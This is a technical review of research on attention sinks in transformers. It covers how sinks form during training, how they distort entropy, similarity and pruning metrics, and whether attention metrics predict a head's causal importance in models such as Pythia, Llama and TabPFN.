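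Whether attention sinks formed depended on what the training loss covered. When it counted only the final prediction, almost no sinks formed under any type of attention. When it also counted the random positions, where a model can do no better than treat all tokens as equally likely, sinks formed. They were more common with softmax and other positive, normalized types of attention than with unnormalized ones. This fits the view that a sink lets a head do nothing, because an induction head that copied a token at a random position would then increase the loss.

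The models are tiny and the sequences have only 13 tokens, so the result may not hold for large language models. The sink score of Varre and colleagues also leaves out the position where induction happens. In a layer of eight heads, some of the sink heads may never perform induction. The evidence is clearest when the second layer has a single head, which has to act as both a sink and an induction head.

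A fair pattern score needs two sets of queries, one where the pattern is present and one where it is absent. It includes the raw score and sink mass for the first set and the sink mass for the second. An induction head then has a high score on the first set and a strong sink on the second, while a head that attends to the sink on both is a different type. Some causal evidence also supports naming a head after its active state. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that in Llama 3 8B, blocking only the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads reduced performance about as much as removing those heads entirely.

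## Tracking attention across training checkpoints

A new transformer spreads its attention almost evenly. Sinks form during pretraining, while heads are also learning which content to attend to, so a full-row metric plotted over training mixes the two changes. Suppose two heads keep the content distributions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) throughout training while each head's sink mass grows from 0.10 to 0.90. The cosine similarity between their full attention rows rises from 0.48 to 0.996. The heads seem to become redundant, although their content distributions haven't changed.

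### When and where sinks form

In a small Llama-style model with about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues saw the sink appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, after one to two billion tokens, and strengthen as training continued. A lower learning rate delayed the sink and left it weaker, even when they trained for longer to compensate. Weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero, raised the sink rate up to a point, from 15% without it to 41% at a setting of 0.5. At 5.0 the sink rate was almost zero, but the model had also become much worse at predicting text.

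Sinks first appear beyond the first few layers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counted sink heads in published checkpoints of Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, another open language model. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appeared at step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training, in eight middle and late layers at once. In OLMo 1B, the first appeared in layer 4 after 10 billion tokens, while layer 2 had none until about halfway through training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also found that sinks grew most sharply in the middle and late layers of a newly trained model with the Pythia-410M architecture.

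Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, with and without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. They published sink rates averaged from various layers upwards, from which one can work out the percentage of sink heads in each group of layers:

| Layers | With BOS, 20B tokens | With BOS, 100B tokens | Without BOS, 20B tokens | Without BOS, 100B tokens |
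|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 45 | 0 | 49 |
| 5–8 | 28 | 80 | 7 | 89 |
| 9–16 | 45 | 85 | 11 | 89 |
| 17–24 | 50 | 94 | 16 | 93 |

After 20 billion tokens, attention sinks were common only in the deeper layers, and they were much rarer in the model without a BOS token. By 100 billion tokens, sinks had spread to layers 3 and 4 and the two models looked similar. Comparing the models at 20 billion tokens would have greatly exaggerated the lasting effect of the BOS token.

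An earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, described three stages in a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. Sinks first appeared in deep layers. Attention in the shallow layers then gathered on several early positions, and finally the mechanism that produces the sink settled into the first two layers. The revised version leaves this account out, so it is weaker evidence than the sink rates, but both show sinks starting in deep layers. If the middle stage is real, dropping only the first token would leave part of the sink in the content distribution for only some of the run.

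The sink rate is also a poor measure of how far training has progressed. After 20 billion tokens, the baseline models of Peng and colleagues had sink rates of 54%, 68% and 33%, in order of increasing learning rate. The model with the lowest sink rate had the highest average score on six language benchmarks. Their gated models also performed strongly, with almost no sinks. Both results are hard to reconcile with their claim that a higher sink rate consistently goes with better performance.

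### Entropy collapse

The best-known use of attention metrics during training is to track entropy collapse. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai and colleagues (2023) measured the entropy of each attention row as training proceeded, and used the term for pathologically low values. They found that collapse accompanied unstable training, in which the loss oscillates or diverges, and argued that preventing collapse makes training more stable.

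A strong sink can produce low entropy without any such problem. With a sink mass of 0.95, a 64-token row has an entropy of at most 0.41 nats, so an alarm set at 0.5 nats would go off for a head that is merely idle.

Full-row entropy is still worth monitoring. When nearly all of a row's attention is on one token, whether or not that token is a sink, small changes in the scores hardly alter the weights, so the scores receive very little gradient. An engineer worried about saturated softmaxes should therefore include the sink when calculating entropy.

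Later work offers several explanations for low entropy. Varre and colleagues cite research by Deng and colleagues (2024) linking collapse to long sequences, and by Bao and colleagues (2024) linking concentrated attention to the eigenvalues of the query and key matrices. Varre and colleagues themselves argue that training favours concentrated attention, even when the task doesn't need it.

They studied a stripped-down head with one trainable score $a_i$ and one trainable value vector for each token. Let $p_i$ be the token's attention weight and $u_i$ the extent to which its value vector points in the direction that lowers the loss. For the logistic loss used in classification, gradient descent with very small steps gives

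$$\dot u_i \propto p_i, \qquad \dot a_i \propto p_i\,(u_i-\bar u), \qquad \bar u=\sum_j p_j u_j$$

where the dots are rates of change. Attention starts out even, and one token has a slightly more useful value vector than the rest. Its score rises because $u_i$ is above average, so it gets more attention. Its value vector then improves faster than the others, which raises its score further. Varre and colleagues prove that all the attention eventually goes to this token, although an even spread could also solve the task. The effect requires the scores and value vectors to train together.

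The proof shows that falling entropy alone isn't evidence that a head has learned to select relevant tokens. It is less convincing as a full account of sinks, because the winning token in the simplified head supplies the entire output, while a real sink has a short value vector and supplies very little. The simplified head also has a single fixed set of tokens, so it can't attend to the sink on one input and to content on another, as induction heads do.

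### The Pythia predictions

Papamichalis and Ruane tested how much of the fall in entropy during training comes from the sink, using checkpoints of the five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The protocol they describe for the 160-million model uses ten checkpoints, from step 512 to the final step, 143,000. At each checkpoint, they measured attention from queries in the second block of 64 tokens to the first 64 tokens across 256 texts.

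Before the runs, they predicted that content dispersion, the log-ratio measure of how uneven content attention is, would stay roughly flat while entropy fell. They recorded the prediction in their code repository, though not in an external registry. The prediction was wrong for most of the models, with dispersion changing by 57%, 72% and 85% in the three smallest and by 42% in the largest. Only the 1-billion-parameter model came close to the prediction, with a change of 16%.

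They then ran an exploratory analysis with content entropy in place of dispersion. For each model, they took the change from the first checkpoint to the one with the lowest entropy and calculated

$$1-\frac{\Delta H(\pi)}{\Delta H}$$

which they describe as the fraction of the drop not attributable to a fall in $H(\pi)$. The falls in content entropy in the table are approximate and follow from the other two columns.

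| Model | Fall in H (nats) | Fall in H(π) (nats) | Share not due to H(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.78 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.55 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Pythia-410M | 2.11 | 0.63 | 70% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.58 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.01 | 0.42 | 79% |

The preprint's abstract summarizes this as "most measured entropy collapse during training is the sink growing, not attention sharpening". By the preprint's own figures, that is false at 70 million parameters and only just true at 160 million. Content entropy also fell by 0.4 to 0.7 nats in four of the five models, and a fall of 0.63 nats cuts the effective number of content tokens by almost half. The sink's share is low in the smallest model mainly because total entropy fell so little there, since content entropy fell less than in the next two sizes.

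Papamichalis and Ruane had a good reason to switch from dispersion to content entropy, since dispersion depends heavily on tokens that get almost no attention. But they switched after the prediction had failed, so the shares are a hypothesis for the next study to test. The shares also come from only one family of models, because they left out a second, such as OLMo, due to the computing it would require. This matters for the apparent trend with size because Gu and colleagues compared five families, and Pythia was the only one in which larger models tended to have stronger sinks.

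The 64-token window is a more serious limitation because it leaves out most recent tokens. If a head learns to attend to the previous token, the rise in that token's score shrinks every weight inside the window by the same factor, and rescaling those weights to sum to one cancels the change. The measurement therefore can't detect one of the most common ways attention sharpens during training. It only supports claims about how heads divide their attention among distant tokens.

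These falls in entropy are also not the collapse that Zhai and colleagues described. The Pythia models trained successfully, and the 410-million-parameter model's average entropy never fell below 1.52 nats, which is equivalent to attention spread evenly over four or five tokens. Testing whether sinks explain the low entropy of failed runs would require checkpoints from those runs.

### Dividing the fall between sink and content

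The percentages also depend on the accounting. Entropy is $H_b(s)+(1-s)H(\pi)$, so a growing sink affects it in two ways. It changes the entropy of the split between sink and content, and it reduces the weight on content entropy. With $\bar s$ and $\bar H(\pi)$ for the averages of the starting and final values, the change splits exactly into

$$\Delta H=\underbrace{\Delta H_b(s)}_{\text{two-way term}}\ \underbrace{-\,\Delta s\,\bar H(\pi)}_{\text{dilution term}}\ +\ \underbrace{(1-\bar s)\,\Delta H(\pi)}_{\text{content term}}$$

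Suppose a head's sink mass rises from 0.10 to 0.60 and its content entropy falls from 3.5 to 3.3 nats. Its full entropy then falls by 1.48 nats, from 3.48 to 1.99. The two-way term is +0.35 because the split between sink and content has become more even. The dilution term is −0.50 × 3.4 = −1.70, and the content term is 0.65 × −0.2 = −0.13.

Other ways of dividing the same fall give different answers:

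| Accounting | Due to content | Due to sink |
|---|---|---|
| Content change at the starting weight (0.90) | 12% | 88% |
| Content change at the midpoint weight (0.65) | 9% | 91% |
| Content change at the final weight (0.40) | 5% | 95% |
| Content change at full weight, as in the preprint | 13% | 87% |
| All of the change in (1 − s)H(π) counted as content | 123% | −23% |

Using the starting weight is equivalent to changing the content first and the sink second, and using the final weight reverses that order. The midpoint averages the two, so neither order gets priority. It is still a convention, but a useful one because reversing the comparison gives the same split with opposite signs.

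Papamichalis and Ruane's formula compares the whole change in $H(\pi)$ with the change in content entropy, $H$, even though a sink reduces the weight of content entropy in $H(\pi)$. The formula therefore understates the sink's share for a single row in which both entropies fall. This can change whether the sink appears to account for most of the fall. If content entropy in the example fell to 2.5 nats instead of 3.3, the formula would attribute 45% of the fall to the sink, while the midpoint split would attribute 64%.

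Calling $(1-s)H(\pi)$ the content term in the table's last accounting is misleading, because it shrinks whenever the sink grows, even if the content distribution stays the same. In all five Pythia models, $(1-s)H(\pi)$ fell by more than the full entropy did, while the two-way term rose by 0.18 to 0.29 nats. Treating $(1-s)H(\pi)$ as the content term would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion, that content explains the entire drop. Papamichalis and Ruane report this split in an appendix and point out that $H(\pi)$ itself changes little.

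For Pythia-1B, content entropy changed so little that all the weightings agree. For Pythia-70M, the sink would account for half of the fall under midpoint weights only if its mass averaged about 0.29 over the two checkpoints. Its average mass in the finished model is 0.08, so the sink probably doesn't account for most of the fall under this accounting either. These estimates use averages, and a precise answer requires splitting the change for each row and then averaging the terms. This is possible because the same head can process the same text at both checkpoints.

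The result also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Measuring to the checkpoint with the lowest entropy gives the largest possible fall and ignores any later recovery. Splitting the change into its terms for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints would show when each term contributed.

### What to hold fixed between checkpoints

Every checkpoint should process the same tokens. Text that the model writes itself is a poor choice because its length and content change as the model improves. The BOS token should also be included at every checkpoint or at none, since its effect varies greatly between models. Peng and colleagues found that removing it cut the sink rate from 87% to 2% in Mistral 7B, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B.

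The rows also need to cover the same tokens at every checkpoint, so the list of tokens to drop should include every position that acts as a sink at any point in the run. An analyst who looks for sinks only in the finished model could miss one that moved during training. Dropping a token from checkpoints where it was not yet a sink is a small problem compared with changing the definition partway through a curve.

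Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden. The share of sink heads in OLMo 1B rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring published checkpoints, but 147 billion tokens of training separate them. The data can't show whether the change took most of that interval or a small part of it. Matching different runs by step number can also mislead, because learning rate and weight decay affect when the sink forms.

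An average over all heads can hide differences in how heads change during training. In Pythia-160M and 410M, Li tracked how strongly attention damps differences between tokens, which changes along with sink formation. The median head reached half of its final damping after 8.4 billion tokens, well after the heads had taken on their roles. Induction heads developed the strongest damping, while previous-token heads never showed it. A falling average could therefore come mostly from one type of head.

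### Following one head

A head keeps the same index throughout a single training run, because training changes its weights in small steps and never swaps it with another head. Layer 5, head 3 at step 100,000 is therefore the same head as layer 5, head 3 at step 1,000, although its function may have changed completely.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected a head in the finished Pythia-160M for its attention to the second mention of a word and followed it back through the checkpoints. The head gave that mention 0.047 of its attention at step 512 and 0.009 at step 2,000, when the model performed worst on the task. Its attention to the mention rose to 0.849 by step 3,000, then dipped to 0.692 before ending at 0.934. In the 410-million-parameter model, the corresponding head peaked at 0.722 at step 3,000 and ended at 0.336.

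Tracking the same head at every checkpoint is important. If an analyst instead picks the highest-scoring head each time, one head could fall from 0.6 to 0.1 between two checkpoints while another rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the curve would stay at 0.6. Selecting heads from the finished model also biases the analysis by leaving out heads that performed the function early in training and later stopped. Repeating the analysis with heads selected at an early checkpoint would reveal them.

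### Matching heads between runs

A head's index has no meaning across separately trained models. Reordering the heads in a layer, together with the matrices applied to their outputs, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the same function can appear at any index in the layer under a different random seed. Comparing head 3 in two models trained from different seeds is therefore no better than comparing random heads from the same layer.

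One remedy is to run both models on the same texts, compute the distance between every head in one and every head in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The sink can determine that pairing. Suppose one run has heads $p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$ and $(0.70, 0.06, 0.24)$, and the other has $q = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06)$ and $r = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08)$, where the first entry is the sink. With the sink kept, Euclidean distance pairs the strong-sink heads with each other and the weak-sink heads with each other, for a total of 0.339 against 0.518 for the alternative, even though the heads in each pair have opposite content preferences. Dropping the sink and renormalizing pairs the heads with identical content distributions, at a total distance of zero.

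By JS divergence, the second pairing is closer even with the sink kept (0.065 against 0.077), although $r$ is the nearest head to $p$. A one-to-one pairing therefore doesn't always match a head to its nearest neighbour, so a study should state which method it used.

Heads can always be paired, even when two models have learned nothing in common, so the quality of a pairing should be judged against a baseline. One option is to find the pairing on half of the texts, measure the distances between paired heads on the other half, and compare these with the distances between randomly paired heads of the same layer. Here too, distances computed at each query position are better than distances between averaged signatures. Functions can also move to a neighbouring layer, so matching heads only within a layer may fail to pair heads that have the same function.

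Pattern scores avoid some of these problems. If both models have induction heads, an analyst can find them in each model by running it on repeated random tokens, then compare the two groups directly. This works only for functions the analyst already knows how to test for.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so heads keep their indices and don't need to be matched. The sinks usually carry over too. Gu and colleagues found sink rates of 92.5% in the base version of Llama 2 7B and 92.9% in the chat version. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 99.0% in the base version and 98.9% in the chat version. Mistral 7B changed more, from 97.5% to 88.3%.

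A shared sink makes cosine similarity high by default. Suppose fine-tuning turned $p$ into $r$, so that the head swapped its preference between two content tokens. The cosine between its old and new rows would still be 0.996. The shortfall from 1 is 36% of the largest that those sink masses allow, but most readers would take 0.996 to mean that nothing had changed.

Two checkpoints can have similar sink rates even if individual sinks have changed. A head whose sink mass falls from 0.95 to 0.35 counts as a sink head both times at the usual threshold of 0.3, although its attention on content has grown from 5% to 65%. The cosine between its full rows at the two checkpoints could then be low even if the head divides its content attention exactly as before.

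A fair comparison includes the sink mass before and after training and a distance between the two content distributions for the same query. Both models must receive identical tokens. Analysts often give a chat model its conversation template and the base model plain text, which changes the opening tokens and possibly the sink. Running both models on both formats separates the effect of the template from the effect of training.

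The content distance also needs a scale. Two useful references are the distance between different heads in the base model and the change produced by further training on ordinary text for the same number of steps. If fine-tuning on a specialized task moves a head no further than training on ordinary text does, the change isn't specific to the task.

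## Whether attention metrics predict what a head does

Even an accurate attention metric doesn't measure what a head outputs, because it uses the attention weights and ignores the value vectors. Two heads with identical attention rows can have unrelated outputs, and a head that spreads its attention over many content tokens can output almost nothing. To find out whether a head matters, researchers intervene in the model and measure how its predictions change. Several recent experiments allow these results to be compared with attention metrics for the same models.

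### Weighting attention by the value vectors

One correction is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector it scales, which gives $p_j\lVert v_j\rVert$ for token $j$. Suppose the sink in $p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$ has a value vector of length 0.05 and the two content tokens have value vectors of length 1. The products are 0.045, 0.08 and 0.02, so the sink accounts for 31% of their sum even though it receives 90% of the attention.

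Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues introduced this kind of measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). In BERT, it gave special tokens such as SEP a much smaller role than attention weights did. This fits Clark and colleagues' view that attending to SEP is a way for a head to do nothing.

These products show which tokens contribute to a head's output, but their sum can overstate its size because value vectors can cancel:

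$$\Big\lVert \sum_j p_j v_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j p_j \lVert v_j\rVert$$

If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with opposite value vectors of length 1, the attention weight times the vector's length is 0.5 for each token, but the two weighted vectors cancel and the output is zero. The norm (length) of the whole output is therefore a better measure of whether a head is active.

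### Finding inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, compared output norms with attention weights in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They tried six scores:

- average attention to the first token
- average row entropy
- the length of the first token's value vector
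- the average length of all the value vectors
- the output norm at the last token
- the output norm averaged over all tokens

They also tested each score divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, for 12 scores in all.

For each input, they zeroed the output of every head that passed a score's threshold. They then measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on two smaller benchmarks. The table shows how many heads they could zero, on average across the models, while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

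| Benchmark | First-token attention | Best other score for each model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |

The comparison favours the last column because it takes the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen on the benchmark itself. But output norms do better too consistently for selection to be the only explanation. An output norm was the best score in 25 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, a value-vector length in nine and first-token attention in eight. Entropy was never the best, perhaps because low entropy also picks out previous-token heads, which do useful work.

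First-token attention and the other scores also select different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold to select about 10% of heads. Except for the layer-adjusted version of first-token attention, every other score shared less than 19% of its selected heads with first-token attention. Random selections would share about 10%.

The results of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues support a claim about attention to the first token, which is narrower than their conclusion that attention weights are "a misleading signal" of inactivity. Output norm and first-token attention differed most in the OLMo-2 models, where the instruction-tuned version could lose 19.5% of its heads when they were chosen by output norm but only 1.5% when they were chosen by first-token attention. These models use a second sink further into the text, which first-token attention doesn't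 measure. Selecting 15% of the instruction-tuned model's heads on MMLU required a first-token attention threshold as low as 0.077, so the selection must have included heads without a strong first-token sink. A fairer test of attention weights would add up the attention on all of a model's sinks.

The output norm can also mislead, because a layer multiplies its heads' outputs by a matrix and adds the results, so the contributions of two heads can cancel. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried measuring each head's contribution after this multiplication in three models, and it made little difference. They could zero 8.3% of heads on average using this measure, compared with 8.6% using the ordinary output norm.

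The set of zeroed heads changes with every input, so an induction head can be inactive on one question and essential on the next. These percentages therefore don't show that a developer could permanently delete an eighth of a model's heads. The benchmarks also require only a single pass through the model. When a model writes a long answer, wrongly zeroing one head could disrupt all the text that follows.

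### Removing heads that look redundant

Papamichalis and Ruane tested whether a head can be permanently removed if its attention resembles another head's. They measured the distance from each head to its nearest neighbour anywhere in the model, then removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of heads with the smallest distances. For language models, they measured the damage by perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 15 tokens. The table gives the results for removing 20% of heads, alongside two random selections for comparison.

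| Model | Intact | JS, sink kept | JS, sink dropped | Content distance | Random selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187 and 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39 and 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 30 and 35 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 | 314 and 171 |
| Pythia-70M | 724 | 662 | 1,254 | 1,355 | 1,556 and 1,085 |
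| Pythia-160M | 131 | 142 | 737 | 722 | 312 and 282 |
| Pythia-410M | 32.4 | 75.2 | 136 | 195 | 69 and 71 |
| Pythia-1B | 21.8 | 44.9 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 85 and 69 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 54 and 47 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, choosing heads by sink-kept JS raised perplexity from 15.3 to 2,094, while choosing them by content distance raised it to 64. Dropping the sink accounts for nearly all of this difference, since sink-dropped JS did almost as well as content distance in this model and better than it in Llama-3.2-3B.

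GPT-2 and the Pythia models show the opposite pattern, with sink-kept JS beating both content metrics in all six. The Pythia-70M result is weak evidence, because the intact model is already so poor that removing a fifth of its heads improved it. The other five models still show that dropping the sink is not always safer for pruning. In the image model, pruning by any of the three metrics left 56% to 58% of the top predictions unchanged, slightly more than the 52% and 54% for random selections.

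In Llama-3.2-1B, sink-kept JS did 7 to 11 times worse than a random order, so it must have systematically selected heads that are important to the model's performance. Papamichalis and Ruane suggest that strong sinks might explain the failure by compressing JS and making the order of heads uninformative, but an uninformative order should do about as well as a random one. The smallest distances tend to be between strong-sink heads, some of which may be dormant induction heads. Measuring the loss separately on repeated and non-repeated text would test whether removing induction heads caused the failure. The procedure can also remove both heads of a similar pair, which eliminates the function they share.

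Content distance wasn't reliably better than chance either. Across ten models and three pruning levels, random removal did better in 15 of 30 cases. The random baseline is imprecise, though. The two random selections for Llama-3.2-3B gave perplexities of 39 and 309, so a convincing comparison would need many more selections.

The best metric can also depend on how many heads are removed. Of the three metrics tested at every level, the full Aitchison distance did best in Llama-3.2-1B when 10% of heads were removed, with a perplexity of 18.2. Its perplexity was 2,480 at 20% and 51,743 at 30%. In Pythia-410M, removing 20% of heads by content distance gave a perplexity of 195, but removing 30% gave 128, even though the larger set includes the smaller one. So the effect of removing a group of heads is not the sum of their separate effects, and a ranking of single heads can't predict it.

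At 20%, perplexity more than quadrupled in Llama-3.2-1B and roughly doubled in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B even with the best attention metric, so heads with similar attention are evidently not interchangeable.

### A different pruning rule and a failed prediction

Papamichalis and Ruane repeated the test with a rule closer to pruning practice. The rule compares heads only within the same layer and postpones removing a head if its nearest neighbour is already marked for removal. At 20% pruning, content distance now gave the lowest perplexity in both Llama models and in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

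| Model | JS, sink kept | JS, sink dropped | Content distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 617 | 2,642 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,733 | 24.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.3 | 28.4 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 | 70.6 | 268 | 449 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.1 | 43.5 | 41.6 |

Content distance has a large advantage over sink-dropped JS only in Llama-3.2-1B. It also leads in Llama-3.2-3B, but by less than the variation between samples of text. Papamichalis and Ruane also count the image model as a strong-sink model where content distance wins, but its sink is very weak and the lead is again smaller than the variation between samples. Sink-kept JS remains better in GPT-2 and every Pythia model.

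In Llama-3.2-1B, the new rule raised the result for sink-dropped JS from 70.5 to 2,642. A result that changes this much with the pruning procedure is weak evidence about the metric alone. The new rule makes two changes, comparing heads within layers and keeping one head of each pair, so it is unclear which caused the increase. Testing them separately would answer this.

If the best metric varies between models, a developer needs a way to choose one in advance. Papamichalis and Ruane noticed that variation in sink mass between heads separated their nine language models by which metric worked best. They measured this variation by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Content distance worked best for the three models with a coefficient of at most 0.36, and sink-kept JS worked best for the six with at least 0.42. They argue that a sink of similar strength in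 every head only adds noise to a comparison, while a sink that varies distinguishes real types of head. Average sink mass can't be used to choose the metric, since GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B both average 0.68 but have different best metrics.

They then fixed these thresholds and recorded predictions for three new models before pruning them:

| Model | Variation in sink mass | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
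| DistilGPT2 | 0.51 | Sink-kept JS | Correct |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.42 | None (borderline) | Sink-kept JS was best |
| OPT-125M | 0.28 | Content distance | Wrong, sink-kept JS was best |

The rule gave the right metric for one model, the wrong metric for another, and no answer for the third. Its success on DistilGPT2 is weak evidence, because DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2, one of the models used to set the thresholds. In OPT-125M, the same-layer version of sink-kept JS gave a perplexity of 57.1, compared with 68.5 for content distance and 46.7 for the intact model. Papamichalis and Ruane accept that the rule describes their original models and isn't a validated way of choosing a metric. For now, the only dependable way to choose is to prune the model and measure the damage.

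### Attention changes after fine-tuning

Large changes in attention during fine-tuning don't necessarily identify the parts of a model that matter for the new task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared changes in attention with causal importance in GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned each model on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured the change in attention as the KL divergence from each original attention row to the fine-tuned row, including the attention sink, averaged by layer.

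To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between two components affects the model's answer. They ran the fine-tuned model on the original text and on a corrupted version with the relevant information masked, such as the answer to a question. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle \nabla_{a_v} L,\ a_v - a_v' \rangle\,\big|$$

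Here $a_v$ is the input to $v$ on the original text, $a_v'$ is that input when $u$ receives the corrupted text, and $L$ is the lead of the correct answer over the strongest wrong one. The gradient estimates how much the lead would change, which avoids testing every connection separately.

Li and colleagues tested the 400 highest-scoring connections with activation patching, replacing their values with those from a corrupted run. This reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections. The method therefore finds important connections, although patching random ones also reduces performance substantially.

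The layers whose attention changed most often didn't have the highest total importance. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. Li and colleagues, relying mainly on layer-by-layer plots, describe the magnitude of change as "only weakly correlated with causal relevance".

This is useful evidence against assuming that a large change is an important one, but the comparison is imprecise. The importance scores include feed-forward blocks, so a layer can score highly even if its attention heads contribute little. Comparing change and importance head by head would address this. A head can also be essential to a task without changing, because it already did what the task needs before fine-tuning. Addressing this problem requires restoring a head's original attention rows in the fine-tuned model and measuring how much performance falls.

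The attention changes are also hard to interpret. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average KL divergence between original and fine-tuned attention was about 7 to 10. If a row originally put all its attention on one token, a divergence of 7 nats would mean that the fine-tuned row gave that token less than a thousandth of its attention. Either almost all the attention moved to other tokens, possibly because sinks moved, or very small weights inflated the average. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the distributions of their head scores barely changed between base and fine-tuned models. The two findings may be compatible, because the models and training differed and heads can exchange roles without changing the overall distribution.

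Li and colleagues also compared the important attention heads with induction heads, which they identified using repeated random tokens. The overlap was highest for GPT-2 on a conversational question-answering dataset, where 17% of the heads in either group were in both. But the 400 connections for that task involve 109 of GPT-2's 144 heads. By my calculation from the published counts, those 109 heads include 19 of the 24 induction heads, compared with about 18 expected by chance. On one sentiment dataset, the important heads include only two induction heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance. A high induction score therefore shows that a head can continue a repeated pattern, but not that a particular task uses the head.

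### Selective attention in TabPFN

Gupta and colleagues compare entropy and importance more directly, because they tested individual heads. The version of TabPFN they studied has 18 layers, numbered from 0, with three heads per layer for attention between blocks of columns. They used two artificial regression tasks. The target is $ab + c$ for three input features in the first task, and the square of the sum of 50 features in the second. The table gives each head's lowest normalised entropy among the five layers they highlight, and the largest change in predictions, in standard deviations, from ablating that head in a single layer.

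| Head | Lowest entropy, 3 features | Largest ablation effect, 3 features | Lowest entropy, 50 features | Largest ablation effect, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.61 (layer 0) | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.63 (layer 6) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.21 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.21 (layer 6) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

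On the three-feature task, heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 both have an entropy of 0.22. Ablating head 2 changes predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, but ablating head 0 has almost no effect. A head with low entropy is therefore not necessarily important.

Gupta and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their suggestion, made in an appendix, that selective attention is nevertheless necessary for a head to be important. On the 50-feature task, head 1's entropy is at least 0.63 in every highlighted layer, yet its largest ablation effect exceeds that of head 0, which is more selective. On both tasks, each of the three heads also has its lowest entropy and its largest ablation effect in different layers.

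Activation patching gave a third picture. They corrupted the input, restored one head's activation from a clean run, and measured how far the prediction recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{patched}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}{\hat y_{\text{clean}} - \hat y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean prediction is 4, the corrupted one is 2 and the patched one is 3, patching has recovered 50% of the difference. On the three-feature task, the largest restorations from patching were similar for all three heads, at 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations, although ablating head 2 had about five times the effect of ablating either of the others. Patching tests whether a head can supply information that the corrupted run lacks, while ablation tests whether the model depends on the head in a normal run.

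For head 2, patching had its largest effect in layer 6, where entropy was lowest. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the head performs a targeted computation there. That is a reasonable lead, but results from one head on two artificial tasks can't establish that entropy is generally lowest in the layer where patching has the largest effect.

Patching can also be misleading. On the 50-feature task, restoring head 1 in layer 17 gave a recovery of −25.5%. The clean information made the prediction worse, probably because it didn't match the rest of the corrupted computation. Another way of corrupting the input barely changed the average prediction, so the denominator of the recovery percentage was nearly zero and the percentages were unstable. Restoring an entire layer's output recovered about 100% at every depth, but this can't identify an important head because it replaces everything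 the later layers receive.

### Which claims need an intervention

An attention metric is sufficient evidence for a claim about attention itself, such as how much of it goes to the sink or whether two heads attend to the same words. Other claims need further evidence:

| Claim about a head | Evidence needed beyond attention |
|---|---|
| It contributes little on a given input | A small output norm |
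| The model doesn't need it | Ablation on text that includes the patterns the head responds to |
| It duplicates another head | Ablation of each head separately and of both together |
| It carries a particular piece of information | Patching between two inputs that differ only in that information |
| Its changed attention explains a gain from fine-tuning | Restoring the original attention rows in the fine-tuned model |

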